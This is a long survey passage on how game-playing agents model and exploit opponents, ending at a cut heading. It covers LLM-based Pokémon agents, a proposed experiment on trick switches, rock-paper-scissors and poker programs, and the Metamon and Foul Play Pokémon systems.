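In September 2026, Zhuo and colleagues published the closest experiment on memory in Pokémon itself. Agents built like PokéLLMon did better with ten past turns in the prompt than with five, but changing the number of past turns made no significant difference for the researchers' own agent, Porimon.

Porimon also had a memory that lasted from one battle to the next. After each battle, the model wrote a short summary and some tactical lessons, and rated how important each Pokémon had been. Once it had ten of these records, the software found the three with teams most like the current ones and added their summaries and lessons to the prompt.

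The memory did not clearly help. Zhuo and colleagues tested two ways of retrieving the records, and the estimated advantage over Porimon without the memory was equivalent to winning about 52 percent of battles. Reliably detecting such a small advantage would take around 5,000 battles between the two versions, so the memory may have helped slightly or not at all.

The agent had a good chance to learn an opponent's habits because it played the same opponent 500 times in a row, starting with an empty memory. But the software retrieved records by comparing teams, and the records had no separate place for the opponent's habits. If an opponent often switched out when threatened, the prompt would include that habit only if the model had written it down as a lesson from a battle with similar teams.

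The opponents were other language-model players and a bot that followed hand-written rules. None of them set deliberate traps, so a memory of earlier tricks could not have helped. Zhuo and colleagues also switched off the reasoning mode of GPT-5.6 Luna to save money. A model that reasoned before each action might have made better use of the same records.

### Pokémon studies that ask for reasons but not forecasts

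Two studies from 2025 had language models battle one another, but neither shows how well the models predicted their opponents. Yashwanth and C ran a knockout tournament, the LLM Pokémon League, with eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Every model had to write a reason for each action. The researchers say these reasons could reveal opponent prediction and "bait plays", among other things, but they give no counts of either.

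They report that the models consistently preferred attacks that did double damage, a preference the player with Kyurem could have exploited. They also say that the models' explanations mentioned immunities, so the models may sometimes have considered what a switch would do. Counting how often stated predictions came true would require a forecast for every turn, made before the model saw the result.

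The tournament result is weak evidence about prediction, because the winner, o4-mini, had an unusually strong team. It picked Kyogre, Groudon, Rayquaza and other legendary Pokémon that most of the models had passed over. It also needed only three wins to take the title.

Jain and colleagues told their models to reason about the opponent's strategy but return only an action, so there is no record of any prediction. The prompt described the current state of the battle but included no log of earlier turns, so an agent like this can't learn that an opponent keeps switching, however well it reasons about the current turn.

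The prompt also makes some of the agent's own switches easy to predict. It instructs the model to strongly consider switching when its Pokémon has a type disadvantage, and describes switching as almost always best when hit points are below 25 percent. An opponent who knew this could choose an attack that would hurt the likely replacement.

Jain and colleagues report that turning off the models' reasoning mode reduced the win rate by 15 percent and the share of attacks that exploited types by 35 percent. This doesn't show whether reasoning helped the models predict their opponents, since it may only have helped them make fewer mistakes about types. The paper is also inconsistent about one of its main results, a 62 percent win rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The summary gives this figure with reasoning on, but the results table lists it with reasoning off.

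In another experiment, at least 30 people each played ten matches against Gemini 2.5 Flash and ten against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jain and colleagues report how difficult the players found these opponents, with average ratings between 3.2 and 4.0 out of 5, but not how often the players won. Those results could have shown whether people learn an agent's habits, because players who had found a weakness should have done better by the tenth match than in the first.

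### Which explanations these experiments test

Most of these studies change something close to the agent's memory, forecast, lookahead or way of choosing, along with something else. None stages a trick switch and changes only one of these four.

| Comparison | Explanation it bears on | Why the result is hard to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's forecasts and its choices with an alternating partner | Fixed reply | There seems to be only one game per pairing |
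| Predicting first in the inspection game | No prediction, or fixed reply | The prompt also made choices more varied |
| Rock-paper-scissors against programmed opponents | No memory or no prediction | The comparison is between models that differ in many ways |
| Five or ten past turns in Pokémon | No memory within a battle | A longer log also contains more facts about the opposing team |
| Lessons from earlier Pokémon battles | No memory between battles | The software chose lessons by team, not by the opponent's behaviour |
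| Reasoning mode on or off in Pokémon | No prediction, or shallow lookahead | Reasoning may also prevent mistakes about types |

Lookahead is the least tested of the four. Every round of rock-paper-scissors has the same payoffs, so thinking several rounds ahead helps only if the player can influence the opponent's later moves. In Pokémon, an action can remove a resource for the rest of the battle, as when PokéLLMon wasted its enhancement.

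### How to stage the trick

A direct test could use a private copy of the battle software and start every trial from the same saved position. The agent would have a dragon move and a general move, and a scripted opponent would have just brought in Kyurem. Tapu Bulu would already have appeared in the battle, so the agent would know that the opponent could switch to it. For simplicity, the damage would be the same as in the earlier example, where the dragon move is better if the chance of a switch is below 5/11.

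The experimenter would then need two opponents, one that switches to Tapu Bulu 20 percent of the time and one that does so 80 percent of the time. An agent that adapts should use the dragon move against the first and the general move against the second. The main result would be how much more often the agent used the dragon move against the first opponent than against the second. Counting only how often the trick worked would be misleading, because an agent that never used the dragon move would never be fooled but would do only half as much damage whenever Kyurem stayed in.

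The agent would meet the same opponent in this position several times. A player who knew the opponent was one of these two types, and thought them equally likely, could estimate the chance of a switch next time at 68 percent after seeing one switch and 32 percent after seeing Kyurem stay. These estimates are on opposite sides of the threshold, so one example would be enough to decide which move was better.

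The experimenter could then change one part of the agent at a time:

- **Memory.** Keep or delete the record of earlier meetings, while leaving the facts about both teams in the prompt. If the record matters, the agent should adapt only when it has it.
- **Prediction.** Ask only for an action, ask for the chance of a switch first, or tell the agent the true figure. If the true figure helps much more than the agent's own estimate, the agent was forecasting badly.
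- **Lookahead.** Give the agent calculated results for one turn or for several, with the same opposing replies in both. The earlier example of an enhancement worth saving, with a 30 percent chance of a switch, would suit this test because the two calculations favour different moves.
- **Fixed reply.** Replace the scripted opponent with one that counts the agent's past choices and plays the best response. Compare the agent's usual way of choosing with a version in which software draws the action at random from the equilibrium proportions.

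The experimenter should record each forecast before the agent acts, preferably as a probability. Written explanations would also be useful if someone sorted them by the pattern they describe. *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (2025) sorts explanations this way for rock-paper-scissors, with separate labels for guesses that the opponent is cycling through the moves, reacting to the other player or choosing at random.

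One more opponent would test whether learning makes an agent easier to trick. This opponent would leave Kyurem in for the first eight meetings and switch it out after that. If an agent with a record of those meetings then wasted the dragon move more often than an agent without the record, memory would have hurt it against this opponent, even if it helped against the others.

The experiment would need only about 960 trials. Distinguishing an agent that uses the dragon move 80 percent of the time from one that uses it 60 percent of the time would take about 80 independent trials in each condition, and two opponents, two memory settings and three forecast settings make 12 conditions. Human players should face the same positions for comparison.

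## How poker and rock-paper-scissors programs model their opponents

An agent's record of its opponent's past choices can hurt the agent if the opponent changes habits. Poker and rock-paper-scissors programmers have worked on this problem since the 1990s. Many of their programs keep explicit counts and probabilities, so we can calculate when such a record helps the agent and when the opponent can exploit it.

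### Counting past choices

In fictitious play, which George Brown published in 1951, an agent counts how often the opponent has chosen each action. It treats those frequencies as the probabilities for the next turn and plays the best response to them. Brown meant this as a way to solve games on paper, with two imaginary players each responding to the other's record. Julia Robinson proved that year that in zero-sum games the players' frequencies approach an equilibrium.

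An agent that uses the method against a real opponent needs a rule for the first few turns, when it has little data. It can start as if it had already seen one switch and one stay, which is the same as assuming that every switching rate is equally likely (a uniform prior). After n turns with s switches, it then estimates the chance of a switch as (s + 1)/(n + 2).

In the damage game with Kyurem, the dragon move is the better choice when the chance of a switch is below 5/11, or about 45 percent. Suppose the human has switched on three of the first four turns. The estimated chance of a switch is then 4/6, so the agent should play the general move, which averages 57 points, compared with 33 for the dragon move.

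The agent's choice follows mechanically from the record of past moves, which the opponent also has, so the opponent can learn to predict it. For example, the rock-paper-scissors program FreqBot2 plays whatever beats the opponent's most frequent move so far, which is close to fictitious play. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) matched it against a player built on the language model Gemma 3. With one point for a win and minus one for a loss, FreqBot2 finished an average of 936.5 points behind after 1,000 rounds.

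### Iocaine Powder and the rock-paper-scissors contests

FreqBot2 was one of the deliberately weak programs in a contest that Darse Billings of the University of Alberta organised in September 1999. He ran a second contest in July 2000. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds, according to *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023). A program could see every earlier round of the match but nothing else that would identify its opponent.

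Billings refused entries that chose at random. In a question-and-answer post, *RoShamBo Programming Competition* (Billings, 1999), he pointed out that such a program would certainly finish in the middle of the field, because on average it breaks even with every opponent. It breaks even with a program that always plays rock, while the leading programs take nearly 1,000 points from that kind of opponent.

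Dan Egnor's program, Iocaine Powder, won the first contest. According to a report that Boing Boing (2002) quotes, it won all 25 tournaments of the open competition and all six sets of a further competition among the best entries.

The program begins with several predictors of the opponent's next move. One uses the frequencies of past moves. Others search the record for an earlier sequence that matches the last few rounds, and predict whatever came next. These matchers cover six lengths of history. Another predictor guesses at random.

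A clever opponent may anticipate any of these predictions, so Iocaine Powder uses each predictor in six ways, which *Rock paper scissors algorithms* calls metastrategies. Three of them apply the predictor to the opponent's record. The other three swap the players' roles and apply it to Iocaine Powder's own record, in case the opponent is using the same method. If the predictor's answer is rock in both cases, the six strategies are:

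| Whose next move the predictor gives as rock | What the opponent is assumed to do | Iocaine Powder's reply |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent's | Plays rock | Paper |
| The opponent's | Expects paper, so plays scissors | Rock |
| The opponent's | Expects rock, so plays paper | Scissors |
| Its own | Plays paper to beat rock | Scissors |
| Its own | Expects scissors, so plays rock | Paper |
| Its own | Expects paper, so plays scissors | Rock |

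Another step of second-guessing in either group leads back to the group's first reply, so six strategies cover every depth of reasoning.

After each round, the program works out how every strategy would have done so far and plays the one with the best record. This is a practical way around the problem with level-k reasoning, because the program never has to deduce how far ahead the other player is thinking. If an opponent starts to anticipate one level, that level's score falls and the program switches to another. If the opponent can predict all its other strategies, the program can fall back on the random predictor.

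Lanctot and colleagues replayed 43 programs against one another, mostly from the first contest, with 1,000 matches for each pairing.

| Program | Average points per match | Largest average loss to any of the programs |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288 | 4 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255 | 5 |
| PhasenBot | 232 | 112 |
| Random play | About 0 | About 1 |
| Always rock | −610 | 1,000 |

Greenberg, by Andrzej Nagorko, adds more predictors and better history matching to Iocaine Powder's design. Greenberg won the second contest and Iocaine Powder came third, according to *Roshambo*, a page by the ICGA, an association for computer games research.

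The last column understates how far a dedicated opponent could exploit these programs. When Lanctot and colleagues trained learning agents against each program separately, the average program's worst loss was 420 points, up from 316 against the rest of the field. A neural network also predicted the contest entrants' moves correctly between 48 and 94 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for a random player's moves. Some of this predictability is harmless, because a program that has detected that its opponent always plays rock should play paper every round.

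### Predicting replies in board games

Board-game programs can use a model of the opponent inside their search. An ordinary search program assumes that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program. In the 1990s, David Carmel and Shaul Markovitch in Israel and Hiroyuki Iida and colleagues in the Netherlands developed an alternative called opponent-model search. At each of the opponent's turns in the search, the program predicts one reply from an estimate of how the opponent judges positions. It then scores that reply using its own evaluation of the position.

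Suppose the program can play move A or move B. After A, the opponent has two replies, worth 2 and 9 to the program. After B, the replies are worth 5 and 6. Ordinary search picks B, which guarantees at least 5. But if the model predicts that this opponent will misjudge the position after A and choose the reply worth 9, opponent-model search picks A. If the model is wrong and the opponent chooses the other reply, the program gets 2.

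Move A is a trap, and this search is a systematic way to look for traps. The adversary that beat the Go program KataGo searched this way, using KataGo's own network as its model of the opponent. A human who sends in Kyurem planning to switch it out makes a similar calculation. Carmel and Markovitch also let the opponent model contain a model of the program, so the search could account for an opponent setting a trap of their own.

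PokéChamp uses only half of this idea, since it predicts a list of likely replies but then assumes the worst of them.

### Estimating hidden cards and betting habits

Billings (2000) described using patterns in an opponent's play as an easily understood form of opponent modelling, and thought programs would probably need it to play poker at world-class level. He and his colleagues at Alberta were building poker programs at the time, including Loki (1998) and Poki (2002).

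In Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards, so once a program has seen its own, an opponent could hold any of 1,225 pairs. The Alberta programs kept a weight for each pair. After every bet, they multiplied each weight by the probability that the opponent would bet that way with that pair. They took these probabilities partly from the opponent's record of folding, calling and raising in similar situations.

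A program can use an opponent's betting record to estimate how likely a bet is to mean a strong hand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an opponent has a strong hand 25 percent of the time and raises with 80 percent of strong hands. If they raise with only 20 percent of weak hands, a raise increases the chance of a strong hand to 57 percent (0.20 / (0.20 + 0.15)). If they often bluff and raise with 60 percent of weak hands, the chance is only 31 percent (0.20 / (0.20 + 0.45)). A program with a middling hand should therefore fold when the cautious player raises but stay in when the bluffer does. Poki used its estimates to set probabilities for folding, calling and raising, then chose an action at random according to those probabilities.

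A later Alberta program, Vexbot, searched ahead with a model of the opponent that it updated during the match. It won gold in poker at the 2003 Computer Olympiad, ahead of Sparbot from the same group, according to ICGA's *Results Computer Olympiad*. Sparbot played close to equilibrium and did not adapt. This is only one result, but it shows that an adaptive program can find weaknesses in a fixed strategy, even one near equilibrium.

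Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, describes the effectiveness of opponent modelling in games with hidden information as "quite limited" so far. One difficulty is that it takes a lot of evidence. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, usually observed an opponent for 5 million hands before calculating a response. They needed about 1 million hands for a reasonable response, which is still more than a human opponent would ever play.

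### Teaching the agent a false habit

An agent that learns from its opponent's choices lets the opponent influence it. Suppose a human deliberately stays in for the first four turns against the agent that counts switches. The agent's estimated chance of a switch falls to 1/6, so it plays the dragon move, which it expects to average 83 points. The human can then switch and take no damage.

The trick works more than once because the old evidence takes time to outweigh.

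| Turn | Estimated chance of a switch | Agent's move | Human's action | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | General | Stays | 50 |
| 2 | 1/3 | Dragon | Stays | 100 |
| 3 | 1/4 | Dragon | Stays | 100 |
| 4 | 1/5 | Dragon | Stays | 100 |
| 5 | 1/6 | Dragon | Switches | 0 |
| 6 | 2/7 | Dragon | Switches | 0 |
| 7 | 3/8 | Dragon | Switches | 0 |
| 8 | 4/9 | Dragon | Switches | 0 |

The human takes 350 points over the eight turns. An equilibrium agent would have scored 436 on average, so the lure is worthwhile even though the human lost many points while teaching the agent the false pattern. A human who knows the agent's exact rule can do much better by staying whenever the estimate is above 5/11 and switching whenever it is below. The agent then averages about 27 points a turn in the long run, half of what it could have guaranteed by ignoring the record and playing the equilibrium strategy.

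In real battles, a player can teach the agent to expect no switch while taking less damage, because some turns matter more than others. The player could stay in while the agent is using weak attacks and save the first switch for the turn when the agent has an enhancement ready. If the attacks in the first four turns did a tenth of the damage, the player would lose 35 points instead of 350.

Forgetting old turns helps the agent a little. If it counted only the last four turns, the human would get two free switches instead of four after the four stays. But an agent with a short memory also learns the next false habit faster.

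Opponents can target the model an agent builds of them. Ge, Xu and colleagues report in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) that existing methods for exploiting opponents are often vulnerable to errors in the model and to deceptive adversaries. In both cases, the agent has to choose how much to rely on an estimate that may be wrong.

### What an agent loses by ignoring habits

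A player can't use a false habit to mislead an agent that doesn't learn from its opponents. Libratus, which beat leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017, is such an agent. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) notes that the program plays close to equilibrium and bases its decisions on the cards and bets of the current hand. Libratus's developers, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, had it study its opponents' bets overnight, but they used those bets to repair gaps in its own strategy.

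The drawback of playing near equilibrium is that a program wins less than it could from weak players. In matches that Johanson and colleagues ran, a program near equilibrium beat a poor program called A60 by 93 thousandths of a small bet per hand. (A small bet is the fixed stake in the early rounds.) A program they built specifically to exploit A60 beat it by 2,170 thousandths. A60 would have lost only 750 thousandths by folding every hand.

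Murgoci and colleagues measured the value of memory more directly. Their agent, AlphaExploitem, has a neural network that reads the record of earlier hands against the same opponent. It trained against a league of strong versions of itself, a wider range of its older versions, and hand-written players with obvious faults, such as raising almost every time. The researchers then tested the same trained agent with the record and with the record hidden. In Leduc hold'em, a small form of poker with six cards, its average winnings were:

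| Opponents in Leduc hold'em | With the record | With the record hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty players used in training | 1.10 | 0.54 |
| Faulty players it had never met | 1.16 | 0.52 |

The figures are in big blinds (a standard betting unit) per hand. An agent trained without any record of earlier hands won about 0.5 from the players in the top row, so hiding the record doesn't seem to have been an artificial handicap. AlphaExploitem nearly broke even against an equilibrium player, losing slightly.

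Only the record changes in this comparison, unlike in the experiments on language models. The result supports the idea that memory helps against players with stable habits, even unfamiliar ones. But nearly all the test opponents followed fixed rules. One, in an even smaller game, switched between reckless and timid play every 50 hands, regardless of what AlphaExploitem did. None of the opponents was designed to teach it a false habit.

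### Relying on the model only in part

Johanson and colleagues developed a compromise called the restricted Nash response. For example, a developer might have a model of an opponent's last version and expect the new version to play 75 percent of hands the same way. The program then assumes the opponent will follow the model with probability 0.75 and otherwise do whatever is worst for the program, and it finds an equilibrium of this modified game. Setting the probability to 0 gives ordinary equilibrium play, and setting it to 1 gives the best response to the model.

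In the damage game, suppose the model gives a 1/6 chance of a switch and has weight w. The highest overall chance of a switch that the human can produce, by always switching when free to choose, is:

w/6 + (1 − w)

If this is at least 5/11, the human can still punish the dragon move, and the agent should keep to the equilibrium strategy and play it one time in eleven. If it is less, the dragon move is better whatever the human does with their free choices. The model therefore affects the agent's choice only when the weight w is above 36/55 (about 0.65), and the agent then always plays the dragon move.

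The sudden jump comes from having one decision with two options. Poker has many decisions, so Johanson and colleagues could adjust the balance gradually. They proved that no strategy with the same worst-case loss does better against the model than theirs. They also found that programs could greatly reduce that loss by giving up a little of their winnings against the model.

They tested the method by building one counter-strategy for each of seven opponents. The results for four of them, again in thousandths of a small bet per hand, were:

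| Opponent studied | Near-equilibrium program against it | Best response against it | Best response against all eight programs | Restricted response against it | Restricted response against all eight programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparbot | 36 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| S1399 | 68 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 |

The best responses did very well against the programs they were built for and badly against almost all the others. Even A60, the weakest opponent, beat every best response except the one built to beat it. The restricted responses won less from their targets but made a profit across the whole group. The near-equilibrium program averaged 56 against the same eight programs, so a restricted response was not always better overall.

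Johanson and colleagues then built a player that chose among four restricted responses according to how much each had won so far, much as Iocaine Powder chooses among its strategies. In 1,000-hand matches against two outside programs that it had not been designed to beat, this player won more than the near-equilibrium program did. A similar player that chose among full best responses did poorly against the same two programs.

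The developer still has to choose the weight. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* describes a later method by Johanson and Bowling that relies on the model more in situations with more observations. This protects an agent from reading too much into four turns, but it protects less against a patient deceiver, who can supply as many misleading observations as the method requires.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

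*Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) defines safe exploitation as taking advantage of an opponent's mistakes while guaranteeing at least the equilibrium result on average. In Ganzfried and Sandholm's approach, an agent does this by tracking what it has gained from the opponent's mistakes, which they call gifts, and risking no more than that.

An action counts as a gift only if it does worse than equilibrium play even against an agent playing the equilibrium strategy. Neither action in the damage game is a gift, because the equilibrium agent averages 54.5 points whether the human stays or switches. Four stays in a row therefore add nothing to the agent's budget. A safe agent would keep playing the equilibrium strategy however predictable the human became, so the false habit would have no effect on it. It would also gain no extra points from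 a human who really never switches.

Now suppose the human has a third option, switching to a Pokémon that takes 100 points from the dragon move and 80 from the general move. This switch is a mistake whatever the agent does. The equilibrium agent averages 81.8 points against it, which is 27.3 more than usual, and this extra becomes the budget.

On the next turn, the agent could play the dragon move with a probability of up to 6/11. At that maximum, it would average 27.3 points on that turn if the human switched to Tapu Bulu. Its total over the two turns would be 109.1, twice the equilibrium average of 54.5, so it would have lost only the gift. If the estimated 1/6 chance of a switch was correct, the same 6/11 probability would average about 69 points on that turn, compared with 54.5 at equilibrium and 83 for always playing the dragon move.

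The budget has to depend on average results, because an agent that bet its lucky winnings would lose the guarantee. A player could still make deliberate mistakes as bait, but on average the player could never win back more than they had lost through those mistakes.

The method also requires the agent to know the equilibrium, or something close to it. Jeary and Turrini note that researchers have applied safe exploitation successfully only to small games, where they usually know the equilibrium in advance. In large games such as no-limit hold'em, even the strongest programs only approximate it. Ge and colleagues argue that the usual standard is too strict for such games because the agent's normal strategy is already exploitable. They require only that adapting to an opponent not make the agent more exploitable than its normal strategy does.

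### Language models as predictors and programmers

Lanctot and colleagues tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, against the old rock-paper-scissors programs. They gave it the record of the match and took the move it rated most likely as its forecast of the opponent's next choice. Their software then always played the move that beats the forecast, so a correct prediction could not go unused, as GPT-4's did when its partner alternated.

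The player averaged 201 points per match, and its largest average loss to any program was 46. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives a score of 155, which ranked fourth, behind Greenberg, Iocaine Powder and one other program. A smaller version of the model, with 400 million parameters, scored −213. Neither version ever chooses at random, so an opponent who could run the same model would know every move in advance.

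Hennes and colleagues repeated the test with Gemma 3. The largest version they used, with 27 billion parameters, averaged 193 points per match. It lost to Iocaine Powder by 36 points per 1,000 rounds and to Greenberg by 29. Those margins are small, and Gemma 3 is far from the strongest model available, so the result is weak evidence about the best current models.

Their main experiment combined the two traditions in another way. They asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write programs that play the game. At each of 20 steps, the researchers' software calculated an equilibrium mixture of the programs written so far and asked the model for a new program that would beat that mixture. In one version, the model could revise a losing program up to ten times.

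The best program it produced for rock-paper-scissors closely resembles Iocaine Powder. It runs 32 predictors and gives much more weight to those that have recently done well. It also estimates how the opponent is predicting its moves, then plays to beat the opponent's likely reply. It averaged 238 points per match, which would put it between Iocaine Powder and PhasenBot in the table of contest programs. Hennes and colleagues acknowledge that the model's training data probably included strategies for such a well-known game, so the model may have recalled much of this design.

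In Leduc hold'em, the best program estimated how likely the opponent was to fold and used this to decide when to bluff. Against a player who always calls, the programs from the most thorough version of the process averaged 110 units over 100 hands, compared with 62 for an equilibrium strategy. They lost only about 4 units when they played against the equilibrium strategy. But modelling an opponent did not help every time. Against a player who always folds, the programs won 42 units, while the equilibrium strategy won 57.

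A program like this is also much cheaper to use, because once finished it makes no language model calls. A language model that plays directly needs 1,000 calls for a 1,000-round match.

### How language-model agents compare

The Pokémon agents store more varied information about an opponent than most of these programs do, but have fewer protections if it misleads them.

| Program | What it stores about the opponent | How it updates | Random choice | Limit on losses |
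|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | A count of each action | Adds the latest action | No | None |
| Iocaine Powder | The match so far, with a score for each strategy | Rescores every strategy each round | Only when the random guess has the best record | No guarantee |
| Poki | Likely hidden cards and betting habits | Reweights them after each bet | Yes | None |
| Libratus | No betting habits | Does not adapt to them | Yes | Close to the equilibrium result |
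| Restricted Nash response | A model made in advance | Needs a new calculation | Usually | Depends on the weight |
| Safe exploitation | A model and a budget | Revises both each turn | Yes | The equilibrium result, on average |
| AlphaExploitem | Earlier hands | Reads the longer record each time | Yes | No guarantee |
| PokéLLMon | A log of the battle | Adds each turn to the prompt | Unplanned, and reduced by its vote | None |
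| PokéChamp | Recent turns and general statistics | Makes new predictions by an unchanging method | Unplanned | Only against the replies it lists |

A log in words has an advantage because a language model can interpret it using general knowledge of how people play, while a program that counts switches starts with no knowledge of a new opponent. PokéLLMon's ladder battles lasted about 19 turns on average, which gives a counting program very little time to learn how its opponent plays.

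Developers could combine this general knowledge with the older safeguards. The language model would estimate the chance of a switch, and ordinary software would calculate the damage from each combination of actions. The software would then solve for a restricted Nash response and draw an action from it at random. The human could still try to mislead the model, but the weight given to its forecast would limit how much this could hurt the agent.

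This would improve on equilibrium play only if the forecasts were good enough to justify a high weight, such as the 0.65 needed in the damage game. Developers would therefore need to measure how accurately the model predicts switches, including those by opponents trying to fool it.

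## What Pokémon tournaments show about agents that search, learn and remember

Some of the strongest Pokémon agents learn from millions of recorded battles, and others use a fast copy of the game to calculate how both sides' actions would turn out. They don't rely on a general language model to guess what the opponent will do. Their ladder ratings and tournament results show how well they do against opponents in general. Two research groups have also measured what happens when an opponent prepares for a specific agent.

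### How Metamon learns from recorded battles

Grigsby and colleagues built Metamon from Pokémon Showdown's recordings of battles. The recordings show only what a spectator would see, so the researchers' software replays each one, infers the missing parts of a player's team from statistics on how people build teams, and works out what that player knew on each turn. It discards battles that remain ambiguous. The resulting dataset covers about 475,000 battles going back to 2014, each seen from both sides, with 38 million decisions.

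The battles come from the first four generations of the game. Players in these formats build their own teams and discover each of the opponent's Pokémon only when it comes onto the field. In modern formats, players see the species on both teams before the battle starts.

Metamon's network is a Transformer, the type of network that language models use, with up to 200 million parameters. On each turn it receives 87 words and 48 numbers, which describe only one of the opponent's Pokémon, the one on the field. To take the rest of the opponent's team into account, it has to use information from earlier turns, all of which it can access. It doesn't search ahead or output a forecast. Grigsby and colleagues still expect it to learn to infer the opponent's team and habits, because an agent that does so wins more often.

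The simplest way to train such a network is to have it imitate every recorded choice, but that copies weak players too. Metamon also learns to estimate Q(h, a), the long-run value of taking action a after history h. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the network's own average choice:

A(h, a) = Q(h, a) − average of Q(h, a′) over the actions a′ the network might choose

In one version of the training, the network imitates a recorded action only if its advantage is above zero. If players facing a newly arrived Kyurem usually did better with a general move than with a dragon move, the network could learn to prefer the general move without calculating the chance of a switch.

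The first large agent trained this way had an estimated 41 to 58 percent chance of beating a randomly drawn player (its GXE), depending on the generation. After Grigsby and colleagues added games between their agents to the training data, the best version reached 64 to 80 percent. They estimate that this put it in the top tenth of active accounts, although many strong players use several accounts. Each of the main agents played at least 400 battles against people, spread over the four generations.

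The 80 percent figure was for the first generation, and it later fell. A tournament required top players to enter the ladder with new accounts, whose ratings started low, and Metamon's rating fell as it met them. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) lists the same agent at 77 percent.

### Testing Metamon's memory and planning

Metamon has a memory, and it learned to value the later effects of its actions. Grigsby and colleagues tested both.

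To test memory, the researchers matched an agent with a shortened record of the battle against the same agent with the full record. They plot the win rates but don't discuss them, and the design would make any result hard to interpret. Each turn's description leaves out the opponent's reserves, so shortening the record removes information about both the opponent's team and its behaviour. The agent might lose because it no longer has a record of the opponent's Tapu Bulu, or because it misses the opponent's habit of switching. Listing the known team on every turn and hiding only the opponent's past choices could separate these two causes.

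The planning test is easier to interpret. Metamon learns several policies at once, each giving a different weight to distant rewards. Each policy has a discount factor γ, and a reward t turns away counts for γ^t of its full value. A win 50 turns away keeps 95 percent of its value with γ = 0.999, but would keep only about half a percent with γ = 0.9, so the agent's choices would depend almost entirely on rewards in the next few turns. Grigsby and colleagues found that the policies with longer horizons won more often, and they used γ = 0.999 in all their other tests.

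This supports the view that agents lose games by giving too little weight to later turns, as PokéLLMon seemed to when it lost to attrition. It also shows that an agent can take the distant future into account without searching that far ahead, because the network learns from past battles how good positions usually are. It doesn't show that a longer horizon protects an agent against a trick switch, which does its damage on the same turn.

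### The version that prepared for the wrong opponent

When Grigsby and colleagues added games between their own agents to the training data, they worried that the network would learn to play as if its opponents were those agents instead of people. They therefore gave the agents odd teams, so that the network would not later treat an opponent with an ordinary team as one of them.

To check whether the precaution was necessary, they trained a version without it.

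| Version | Games added to the training data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SynRL-V1 | Self-play with odd teams | Better than earlier versions |
| SynRL-V1+SP | SynRL-V1 against recent versions of itself, with realistic teams | Much better against SynRL-V1, but inconsistent gains against people |
| SynRL-V2 | Self-play with odd teams, games against imitation-trained agents, and new human games | Best overall |

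In the recordings, SynRL-V1+SP played against people as if they were SynRL-V1. This may be because roughly two-thirds of its training examples with realistic teams came from its predecessor. The researchers had added about 2 million records of self-play with such teams to about 950,000 from human games, with each record covering one player's side of a game.

SynRL-V1+SP failed because its expectations came from the wrong population of opponents. None of the four explanations for PokéLLMon's wasted attack fits this failure very well. The agent had a record of the battle, took its opponent into account and valued the distant future. It resembles the best responses in poker that did very well against one program and poorly against the rest.

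Grigsby and colleagues report that Metamon also sometimes made nonsensical choices in long battles, particularly against rare teams or uncommon strategies. A player who knew this could choose a rare team on purpose, although the researchers don't report anyone doing so.

### How Foul Play searches

Patrick Mariglia's program Foul Play searches ahead rather than learning from recorded games. In *Foul Play* (2025), Mariglia explains that it judges positions with a hand-written formula instead of a trained network. Other programs had already done well on the ladder with search. One of them, described in Wang's *Winning at Pokémon Random Battles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2024), combined search with a network trained through self-play and reached eighth place in one random-team format.

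The program first has to estimate what the opponent is hiding. It starts with likely sets of moves, items and abilities for each Pokémon, taken from usage statistics, forum posts and recorded battles, and rules some out as the battle goes on. If a Pokémon takes damage from hazards when it comes in, it can't be holding Heavy-Duty Boots, which would have prevented it. The damage an attack does gives clues about a Pokémon's strengths, and the order in which two Pokémon move helps narrow down how fast each one is.

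Foul Play then draws several complete versions of the opponent's team, picking likelier versions more often, and searches each one separately. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which spends more time on continuations that look promising. It can follow these for ten turns or more, while it drops others after two or three. An earlier version of the program examined every continuation equally and reached only about five turns. To save time, Foul Play groups similar damage results unless the difference decides whether a Pokémon faints.

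Because both players choose at once, Foul Play uses decoupled UCT, with separate scores for each side. On every pass, each side picks the action with the highest value of:

average result so far + c × √(ln N / n)

Here N is the number of passes through the position, n is how often that side has tried the action, and c sets how much the search explores. Rarely tried actions get a bonus, so the search keeps returning to them.

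In the damage game with Kyurem, the agent's side would soon find that the dragon move does 100 points of damage when the human stays. The simulated human would then start to switch, because switching reduces the damage to zero. Once the simulated human had switched half the time, the dragon move would average 50 points and the general move 55, so the agent's side would start to choose the general move more often. The simulated human would then stay more often. The search can therefore discover the trick without using a language model to predict likely replies, but, as Yu found, the resulting proportions may be easy to exploit.

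Foul Play estimates the opponent's hidden team. The competition entry describing the program mentions no estimate of whether a given opponent switches a lot, so Foul Play would presumably treat a habitual switcher the same as someone who never switches.

It is also unclear from the published descriptions whether Foul Play makes its final choice at random. In the basic form of the method, according to Yu, a player takes the action that the search has tried most often, which would be a fixed rule. Even under that rule, Foul Play might reply differently to the same position, because it draws a new sample of possible teams for each search. But nothing would make that variation match the equilibrium proportions. The program's code is public, so a researcher could run it many times from one saved position and count its choices.

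### The PokéAgent Challenge

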